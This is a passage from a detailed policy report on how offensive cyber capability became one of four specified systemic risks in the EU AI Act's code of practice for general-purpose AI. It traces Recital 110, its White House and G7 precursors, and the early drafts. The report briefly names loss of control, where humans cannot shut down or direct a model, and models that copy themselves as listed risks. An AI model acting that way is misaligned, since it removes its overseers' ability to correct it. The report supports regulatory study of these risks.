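# Cyber offence as a systemic risk in the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

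## The EU's duties for the most capable AI models and the code of practice

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on AI. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and places extra duties on the companies that supply the most capable ones. Those companies must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which the Act defines only in general terms. A recital in the preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities as something to watch, but no article explains how a company should test for them or how much risk is too much.

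The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter and have a model in the top category must always assess four named risks. One is cyber offence, roughly the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks.

### Which models the duties cover

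*Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model broadly, as one that shows "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The definition has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission has added a rule of thumb in guidelines. According to the Commission's Q&A on the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute) and it can generate language, images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on a large dataset. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they allow exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that do not.

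The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or commissions it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers based outside the EU are covered too. Offering a model through a programming interface, a download or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market, as does building it into an app. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, which very little fine-tuning does.

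The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk.

That narrower category depends on two further definitions in Article 3. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve, and a model that met it in 2024 might fall well short today. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or reasonably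 foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses and products that depend on the model.

Taken literally, the word "specific" limits systemic risk to harm that only models at or near the frontier make possible. A crude phishing email would not seem to qualify, however much damage phishing does overall, because a small, years-old model could write it just as well.

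The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as a model with systemic risk if appropriate technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The article also requires the Commission to amend this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The figure was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026, two years after the Act became law.

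A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a weak argument does not delay them.

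### The four duties

Article 55(1) contains the extra duties themselves. In the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of an online copy of the Act that this non-profit organisation maintains, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
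2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
3. track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The reports on incidents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and to national authorities where appropriate. (Legally the two names are interchangeable: Article 3 provides that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission.)

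Cybersecurity in the fourth duty means protecting the model from theft and tampering. Cyber offence, meaning attacks that people carry out on others with the model's help, falls under the risk assessment in the second duty. The two are connected because the code lists a model's vulnerability to theft as a possible source of systemic risk.

These obligations are broad. Article 55 does not specify which risks a company should look for, how rigorously it should test a model or what its reports should contain.

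### How the code came about

Article 56 gives the AI Office the job of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice to fill that gap. A code should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and the issues it addresses should include the type and nature of the systemic risks, with their sources where appropriate (Future of Life Institute, *Article 56*). That clause is the legal basis for the code's list of named risks. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which the drafters missed by about ten weeks. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules itself.

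The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. The process began in July 2024 and included three rounds of consultation. In a Q&A last updated in July 2026, the European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Its announcement when the code was published, reproduced in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, gave a lower figure of over 1,000 stakeholders. They came from AI companies, universities, civil society and rightsholders' groups, and member states also took part.

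The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists four working groups. One handled transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and the other three handled the assessment, technical mitigation and governance of systemic risk. The finished code combines the work of those three in a single Safety and Security chapter, which sets out a way to meet the Article 55 duties and is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The other two chapters, Transparency and Copyright, are for every provider.

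Appendix 1.4 of that chapter names four "specified systemic risks". The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives them in this order:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence;
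- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, starting from a wider set of possibilities that includes major accidents and threats to democratic processes, and decide whether each one meets the Act's definition. The code already classes the four specified risks as systemic, so a signatory cannot leave out cyber offence even if its model is mainly a writing assistant.

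In a statement on the day of publication, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter said they had drafted it "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would face the systemic-risk obligations. They wrote that the 10^25 threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to use the tools it has. It could raise the threshold, set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore criteria other than compute, or declare that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

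A company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations but is less capable than the leading models must either persuade the Commission that the model should not be classed as posing systemic risk or carry out a risk assessment that the code's drafters designed for a few very large developers.

The chairs also wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. The Commission has committed to reviews at least every two years, which is a long time for a risk that changes as quickly as cyber offence. It has also said that it may propose a streamlined process for updates, but it has not promised a process for emergency updates.

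### What signing does and does not give a provider

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that signs and follows the code can therefore point to it when the AI Office asks how it meets its duties. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission (2025) commits to focusing enforcement for such providers on whether they follow the code. It also mentions increased trust, a vaguer benefit that probably means fewer demands for information.

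Under Article 55, providers may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. This is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Article 55 gives providers that comply with a harmonised standard a "presumption of conformity", but it gives no such presumption to those that follow a code. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the Act means.

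The original Article 56 of the Act allowed the Commission to make a code more binding by approving it and giving it "general validity within the Union". The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, replaced the paragraph containing this option. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. The new wording (Council of the European Union, 2026) omits the option, so the code remains voluntary, with no obvious route to becoming binding. It also makes the Commission alone responsible for judging whether a code is adequate, though the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

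Officially, the code adds no obligations to those in the Act, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Safety and Security chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Both can be true because the Act's duties were demanding from the start, and the chapter spells out what meeting them involves.

Providers can sign the code or withdraw from it at any time. They can also sign only some chapters, but they then lose the benefits for the chapters they leave out. When the text changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version.

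A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares these measures with those in the code. The provider may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. A non-signatory does not have to treat cyber offence as a separate category, but a gap analysis that left it out would be hard to defend, because it is one of the four risks the code specifies.

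### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. The Commission also lists xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in a separate note. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. On cyber offence, it is in the same position as OpenAI or Google.

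Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign. The number of signatories has fallen since August 2025, when Euronews put it at some 26 companies, and the Commission's list does not include a reason for the drop.

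The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies are assessing cyber offence. Many of the 21 signatories are small or specialised firms, and the Commission says the Safety and Security chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers. A provider with no systemic-risk model may sign the chapter voluntarily, but must then specify which of its models it will apply the measures to.

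### When the duties apply

The Act has taken effect in stages, beginning with its entry into force, which the European Commission dates to 1 August 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties start to apply to providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
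| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties applied but the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives requests for information, access to models and recalls as examples of these powers. The AI Office promised that during this year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them catch up. It gave non-signatories no such assurance.

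Providers have more time to bring older models into compliance. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models under the systemic-risk obligations. All three were already on the market, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. The duties have applied to every new model with systemic risk from its first day on the EU market.

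## Recital 110: how offensive cyber capabilities entered the AI Act

The articles of the AI Act require providers to assess systemic risks but do not list them. The nearest thing to a list is in Recital 110, one of the 180 numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and explain their purpose. This recital is the only place where the Act mentions offensive cyber capabilities.

### The three sentences of the recital

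The European Commission's *Recital 110* opens by stating that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" negative effects relating to major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and public health and safety. It also lists effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. These effects can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider must look for risks before any damage occurs. A cyber-attack that closed several hospitals would fit more than one of these examples, although the opening sentence does not mention computers.

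According to the next sentence, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. Other factors include misuse, the model's reliability and security, its autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it and whether users can remove its guardrails. Several of these matter a great deal for cyber-attacks. A model that can run commands on a live network is more useful to an attacker than one that can only suggest them. If a provider offers a model for download, it cannot restore safeguards that others remove.

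The last sentence lists matters that "international approaches have so far identified" as needing attention. There are eight:

- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems in controlling models and aligning them with what humans want;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- the effects of interaction and tool use, such as control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure;
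- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction, damaging as much as a whole city or field of activity.

The recital does not rank these items or set a threshold for how serious any of them must be. The words "so far" also limit the list to what governments and companies were worried about in late 2023.

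Recital 110 mentions critical infrastructure under tool use rather than under offensive cyber capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of *Recital 110* links the term to its legal definition in Article 3(62), which borrows the definition in Directive (EU) 2022/2557, a law on the resilience of essential services. The two items overlap. If an attacker uses a model to break into a water company's control system, both apply. If the company connects a model to its pumps and the model sets them wrongly, only the tool use item applies, because there was no attack. Stealing customer data from an online shop with a model's help is a cyber matter that does not involve critical infrastructure.

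### Discovery, exploitation and operational use

The cyber item consists of "offensive cyber capabilities" and an example: "such as the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled". The official text omits "which" after "in". The Act does not define the three stages, but the terms are familiar in computer security.

Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw that an attacker could use. Suppose a hospital's staff log in from home through remote-access software that mishandles unusually long passwords. Someone who notices this, by reading the program's code or by feeding it many odd inputs, has discovered a vulnerability.

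Exploitation means turning the flaw into a way to break into a system. Many flaws only make a program crash, and it can take considerable skill to craft an input, called an exploit, that makes the program run the attacker's commands instead.

Operational use is the least precise of the three terms. It most naturally means using such tools in a real attack: choosing the hospital as a target, getting in, moving from the login server to the patient records, avoiding detection, and stealing or encrypting the data. A model's autonomy and access to tools matter most at this stage because it involves many steps and decisions.

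The words "such as" make the three stages examples, so other kinds of help with an attack could also count. The item also sets no threshold of scale, sophistication or harm. Read alone, it would cover a model that helps a student find a planted bug in a training exercise. Any limit has to come from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

### From the White House to the G7 to the Act

The three stages appeared together in July 2023, in commitments AI companies made to the US government. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of the commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), starts with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses. The companies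 promised to give "significant attention" to five areas, one of which was cyber capabilities, including how systems can "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use".

These promises covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

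In October 2023, the G7 adopted similar language in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which is also voluntary. The code makes two small changes to the cyber item, replacing "cyber capabilities" with "offensive cyber capabilities" and "aid" with "enable". It also adds interference with critical infrastructure to the item on tool use, where the US text had mentioned only physical systems.

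Recital 110's drafters almost certainly worked from the Hiroshima code, although the recital does not name its sources. Both texts use the words "offensive" and "enable", and their passages on chain reactions are nearly identical. Both also mistakenly omit the comma after "design" in the White House text's reference to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use".

Of the eight items, only the one on misuse and control has no counterpart in either list. Its wording matches a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed to at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

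| | US commitments | Hiroshima code | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | October 2023 | Adopted 2024 |
| Name of the item | Cyber capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Discovery, exploitation and operational use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caveat about defensive uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Not in the list | Under tool use | Under tool use |

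The main difference is that Recital 110 omits the caveat, found in both earlier texts, that cyber capabilities can also help defenders and that a developer may have good reason to build them in. Security teams routinely find and exploit flaws in their own software to learn what to fix, so a model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws is valuable to defenders as well as attackers.

The omission may simply have been an editing decision, since the drafters shortened other items too. In the Hiroshima code, the item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to lower barriers "including for non-state actors", and the drafters left those words out of the recital. The missing "which" also suggests that somebody was shortening the text in a hurry.

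Its legal effect is probably small. The recital calls for attention to offensive capabilities and does not ask providers to remove them, so a company can still build a model for security researchers if it assesses and mitigates the risks. But the recital gives no support to a provider that wants to weigh the benefits to defenders against the help to attackers.

### A late addition to the negotiations

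The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 was mainly about particular uses of AI, such as in medical devices or recruitment. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 also covered foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) says the position required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. That list did not include cyber-attacks.

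The list in Recital 110 seems to date from the last days of the negotiations. On 28 November 2023, the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a compromise on general-purpose models. This text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), already defined systemic risk and set out duties, but it had no recital listing the risks. Its definition referred to "national security, public policy and public health", whereas the final one refers to public security.

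The final round of talks between Parliament and Council began on 6 December. Negotiators provisionally agreed the rules on foundation models in an opening 22-hour session, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. The outcome was close to a Commission proposal for a compromise between Spain's tiered rules and the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy preferred.

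Kutterer worked from a leaked presidency text of 7 December and described a recital that drew on international concerns about misuse, including "enhanced cyber warfare capabilities". The list therefore entered the text between 28 November and 7 December, weeks after the G7 published its code. Kutterer was paraphrasing, so the exact wording at that point is uncertain.

The passage had its familiar wording by 21 January 2024, when it appeared as recital 60m in *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a draft circulated by the Austrian law firm Schönherr. The text's origin is labelled "GSC", the General Secretariat of the Council, but most of the neighbouring recitals have the same label, so it does not show who proposed the cyber item.

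Five days later, the presidency sent member states the final compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to its covering note, negotiators spent January aligning the recitals with the articles they had agreed in December. The cyber item was the same as in the draft of 21 January and did not change in the published law. In the surrounding sentence, "devote attention", the phrase in the Hiroshima code, became "pay attention". Parliament adopted the agreed text on 13 March 2024, according to the Council of the European Union.

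The wording probably received little scrutiny, because there was so little time between the first draft and the political deal. That makes it hard to argue that legislators meant anything very precise by "operational use" or left out the defensive caveat for a reason.

### What a recital can do in law

A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a recital may clarify the meaning of a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a law's preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a recital cannot justify interpreting a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

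The Commission therefore could not fine a provider for breaching Recital 110, but it could act under Article 55 against a provider that had ignored cyber-attacks in its risk assessment. The recital would be evidence that legislators had such attacks in mind when they wrote about systemic risk.

The articles themselves do not mention offensive capabilities. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by the kinds of harm it can cause, without naming any technology or method of attack. Article 51 classifies models by their general capabilities, and Article 55 uses the word "cybersecurity" only for the protection of the model and its infrastructure.

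Annex XIII sets out the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, and none of them is about cyber-attacks. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size and quality of the training data, the amount of compute, the model's autonomy, and the number of business and other users. Recital 111, which explains the classification and is available on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, also mentions the tools a model can use, but not what it might do to other people's systems.

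Skill at hacking does not by itself bring a model into the systemic-risk category. A small model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute could be exceptionally good at finding software flaws and mediocre at everything else. The Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk. The Commission could try to designate it, and good results on hacking tests might count as evidence of its capabilities, but the Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of models above the threshold. A large general model falls into the category even if it is poor at hacking, and its provider must then consider cyber risk along with the other systemic risks.

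### How Article 56(1) brings the list into the code

Under Article 56(1), the AI Office must take "international approaches" into account in its work on codes of practice. Recital 110 uses the same phrase to introduce its list. Read together, the provisions direct the drafters of a code towards offensive cyber capabilities because, according to the recital, international approaches had already identified them.

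The phrase "international approaches" appeared in drafts of the Act before Recital 110's list of risks did. In the Council of the EU text of 28 November 2023, providers of models with systemic risk had to take international approaches into account when helping the Commission facilitate codes of practice. By the Council's compromise text of January 2024, that job had passed to the AI Office. The same text also contained a recital expecting codes to help establish "a risk taxonomy of the type and nature of the systemic risks". A taxonomy needs named categories, and Recital 110 was the obvious place to look for them.

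The early drafts of the code reused some of Recital 110's wording on cyber-attacks. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from CSIS, a research centre in Washington, dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. Digi-Con's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists six principles behind that draft, including consistency with international standards and practice, which it links to Article 56(1).

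This legal link is fairly weak. The drafters could take an approach into account without copying it, and Article 56(1) does not identify which approaches count. They could have considered the Hiroshima code carefully and still given cyber offence a smaller role. They could also have restored the caveat about defensive uses, since it is part of the approach that the recital draws on.

### Is a recital enough?

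A provider could argue that the code should not oblige every signatory to assess offensive cyber capabilities, because the Act mentions them only in a recital and recitals create no duties. On this view, a code of practice is supposed to explain how to meet the Act's duties, but this requirement adds a new one.

This argument is weak because the duty comes from Article 55 rather than the recital. Article 55 applies to every systemic risk, and the definition in Article 3(65) expressly covers harm to public security. In *Tsakouridis* (2010), a case on the free movement of people, the Court of Justice held that a threat to essential public services may affect public security. A cyber-attack that disabled hospitals or the electricity supply across several countries would plainly qualify, and would probably also count as harm to public health and to safety. A provider would therefore have to consider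 such attacks even if legislators had deleted Recital 110.

A better objection concerns the word "specific" in the same definition. Kutterer observed that most of the risks OpenAI had described for GPT-4, which included cybersecurity, had already appeared in smaller models. On a strict reading, those risks would not be systemic. Kutterer found it unclear which risks count as specific to advanced models, and questioned why the law should exclude older risks that might become systemic later.

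Recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities as an example of systemic risk, which would be pointless if no cyber risk were specific to high-impact capabilities. A court would therefore have good reason to accept that at least some cyber risks meet the definition. But under *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*, the recital cannot override the word "specific", so help that any model can give, such as explaining a well-known flaw, remains outside the definition. The most defensible cyber category is limited to attacks that frontier models make newly possible or much easier. This category is narrower than the recital's wording, and the code's eventual focus on large-scale, sophisticated attacks supports the narrower reading.

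The recital does less to explain why cyber offence became compulsory when other items did not. It gives harmful bias and discrimination the same standing, yet they are not among the code's four specified risks. Carey argues that the Act gives "systemic risk" little content and leaves the people who write and apply the code, including the companies that build the models, to decide what it covers. Carey thinks this favours risks that developers can quantify and model technically, and cites a draft of the code that moved risks to fundamental rights into a list for optional consideration. Cyber offence suits those methods unusually well. A tester can give a model a vulnerable computer to attack and check whether it gets in, but there is no comparable test for the erosion of a right.

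A court may never have to decide any of this, because a company that thinks the cyber category goes too far can decline to sign the code and defend its own risk assessment to the AI Office.

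## The first two drafts: from offensive capability to large-scale attack

The code's drafters had to turn Recital 110's phrase "offensive cyber capabilities" into a risk that companies could assess. The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, covered almost any ability to find or exploit software flaws. The second, published on 19 December, narrowed this to capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and the final code keeps that limit.

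### One line in the first draft

Measure 6.1 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six types of risk that signatories would treat as systemic. Cyber offence was first on the list. The others were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

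The definition of cyber offence was a single line: "Risks related to offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation." The drafters included two of the recital's three stages and left out operational use, the attack itself. The words "such as" kept the list open, so help with running an attack could still count. But defenders also carry out both of the listed activities.

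The line also had no threshold of scale or harm, whereas the items on manipulation and discrimination both included the words "large-scale" and the item on chemical and other weapons referred to attacks. A model that scans customers' code and reports bugs for their programmers to fix would fit the definition because it discovers vulnerabilities, even if it found only minor ones.

Under the preamble, signatories were to interpret the list, in cases of doubt, in light of each risk's severity and probability and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The bug scanner's provider could have used this clause to argue that its product was harmless, but the argument would have been awkward because Measure 6.1 stated without qualification that signatories "will treat the following as systemic risks".

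The draft's taxonomy separated the types, nature and sources of systemic risk, a division that CSIS traces to Recital 110. Cyber offence also appeared among the sources, where cyber-offensive capabilities came first in a list of "dangerous model capabilities". Because the draft defined the risk as little more than "risks related to" those capabilities, the risk and its source were hard to tell apart.

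Signatories would have had to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, including one where the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. A company could then have measured its model's hacking ability and treated the result as a measure of likely damage.

The list of capabilities came with a reminder that many of them are also important for beneficial uses. This restored, in general terms, the caveat about defensive uses that Recital 110 omits, but it did not affect whether a signatory had to assess cyber offence.

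### The open questions and the replies

Below the list of risks, the drafters asked what criteria they should use to decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks they should add on that basis, and how the code should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They had chosen six risks without publishing any criteria, so the answer to the first question could have changed the status of cyber offence.

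Participants had two weeks to respond. The survey form, the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, for each answer on the taxonomy. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions. The AI Office kept them confidential, but several organisations published their own.

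ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, wanted the code to cover only foreseeable risks "reasonably related to the intended use cases" of the AI. That test would exclude most cyber offence, because no mainstream provider intends its model to help criminals break into computer systems. Oddly, a company selling a model for security testing would have to assess cyber risk, while the provider of an equally capable general chatbot could ignore it. The test also doesn't fit the AI Act well, since Recital 110 lists deliberate misuse as a concern and the definition of systemic risk does not mention intended use.

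Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argued instead in *On the EU AI Code of Practice* that "less is more": the code should include only risks that developers can measure before release. They thought cyber offence met this standard, and pointed out that all the major Western developers already tested for it under voluntary commitments. They also wanted any risk added later to be extreme, equivalent to more than $10 billion in damage. Cyber offence was already on the list, so this threshold would not have applied to it.

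They also wanted companies to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond that of models already available. This would spare a company from answering for help that attackers can easily get elsewhere. But if each new model is only slightly better than the last, none adds much risk, even though the total increase over two years may be large. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal, and Brundage and Ball accepted that somebody would still have to define it.

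CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels civil society group, argued from marginal risk that cyber offence should be less prominent. It objected that the list began with cyber offence and weapons risks, without clear evidence that current or imminent models added much risk beyond that of existing technologies, and ended with discrimination, which was well documented. It asked the drafters to put the least speculative risks first or to state that the order was random. It also asked for a broader definition of discrimination and, to protect free expression, narrower definitions of some other risks.

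CDT Europe cited a research paper from February 2024 and a US government report from that July, so its evidence concerned models much weaker than today's. Regardless of that evidence, CDT Europe was right that the one-line definition was too broad, because it would have covered a model that added no risk.

Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, criticised the whole list, but was less critical of cyber offence. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), published on 12 December, describes cyber offence and discrimination as "more grounded in specific models of harm" than the other four risks. But the company doubted that developers could connect either risk to measurable features of a model without knowing how people would deploy it.

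Hugging Face proposed categories of risk based on how harm comes about. One was the drastic scaling up of abuse, such as hackers using AI to search terabytes of data for vulnerabilities and leaked secrets and then exploit them automatically. It also suggested benchmarks that measure a model's performance on legitimate and hostile tasks together, to show the trade-offs. For cyber-attacks, the two scores would probably rise together, since finding a bug to fix is largely the same task as finding one to exploit.

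Hugging Face disagrees with Brundage and Ball less than it seems to. A developer can run the kind of test Brundage and Ball had in mind, checking before release whether a model can break into a practice network. The result does not show how many real networks attackers will break into, because that depends on who gets the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

### The definition of 19 December

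Measure 3.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to five "selected" risks. The drafters made automated AI research part of loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". Cyber offence stayed at the top of the list, and the drafters did not add the statement about ordering that CDT Europe had requested.

The definition now covered "offensive cyber capabilities that could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems such as critical infrastructure. Its three examples were automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation and attack scaling.

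Read literally, the draft's definition covers only attacks that are both large-scale and sophisticated, and the draft does not define either term. The definition would exclude a crude phishing campaign against a million people, and even a very sophisticated break-in if it targeted a single ministry.

The reference to critical systems does not clearly change this. The word "including" makes attacks on critical systems examples of large-scale sophisticated attacks rather than an alternative to them. A small attack on one water company would therefore seem not to qualify, although a regulator might well disagree. The reference does bring critical infrastructure into the definition of cyber offence, whereas Recital 110 mentions it only under tool use.

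The word "could" broadens the definition to cover any capability that makes such attacks possible, however unlikely they are. The nightly bug scanner no longer fits if it finds only minor bugs, but it still fits if it finds serious, unknown flaws in software used by thousands of companies, because an attacker could use the same findings. The draft's item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a note protecting legitimate research, but the cyber item has no equivalent for defenders. Whether a tool fits therefore depends on how powerful it is, regardless of what its maker intends.

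The examples changed too. Vulnerability discovery became "automated", and "exploit generation", which means writing the attack code, replaced "exploitation". Attack scaling was new and presumably means running an attack against many targets at once. The examples still left out operational use, so a model that moved quietly through a single network for weeks, collecting passwords, would not match any of the three well.

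The drafters did not explain the new cyber wording in their notes on the changes. Comments probably had some influence, since CDT Europe had objected to overly broad definitions and "attack scaling" resembles Hugging Face's category of scaled-up abuse.

The definition still did not mention marginal risk, though the preamble allowed a less detailed assessment if a new model had the same capabilities and tendencies as models already deployed safely. But the drafters also added a clause on the precautionary principle, the idea that incomplete scientific evidence is not a reason to ignore a possible danger. Under this clause, signatories would consider where research and development were heading when they identified risks. The lack of evidence that CDT Europe had pointed out would therefore have been a weak reason to set cyber offence aside.

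### Why a capability is not a risk

The drafters also tried to separate cyber offence from the capability behind it. They explained that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but belong in the analysis of risk. They dropped the word "dangerous" from the heading of the capabilities list and added that a model with one of these capabilities does not necessarily pose a systemic risk. Cyber-offensive capabilities stayed on the list as a source of risk.

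The comments had given them reason to do so. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) had objected that one of the "dangerous" capabilities, long-horizon planning and forecasting, was very generic and common in low-risk business software. The committee, part of an international society for computing professionals, wanted the code to explain when such capabilities become dangerous. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an academic review, also lists types of systemic risk separately from their sources.

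The distinction follows from the Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Both depend on who uses a capability and against whom. For example, a model might be able to find unknown flaws in the remote-access software that hospitals use. If its provider lets anyone download the model, a criminal group could break into hundreds of hospitals before the software company issues a fix. If the provider gives access only to the software company, the risk is much lower even though the capability is the same, because the main result is likely to be more secure software.

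The second draft turned this into a procedure. For each risk, a signatory would:

1. identify the pathways, or chains of events, through which the model could cause it;
2. consider sources such as the model's capabilities, its access to tools, its release strategy and the balance between attackers and defenders;
3. estimate the level of risk;
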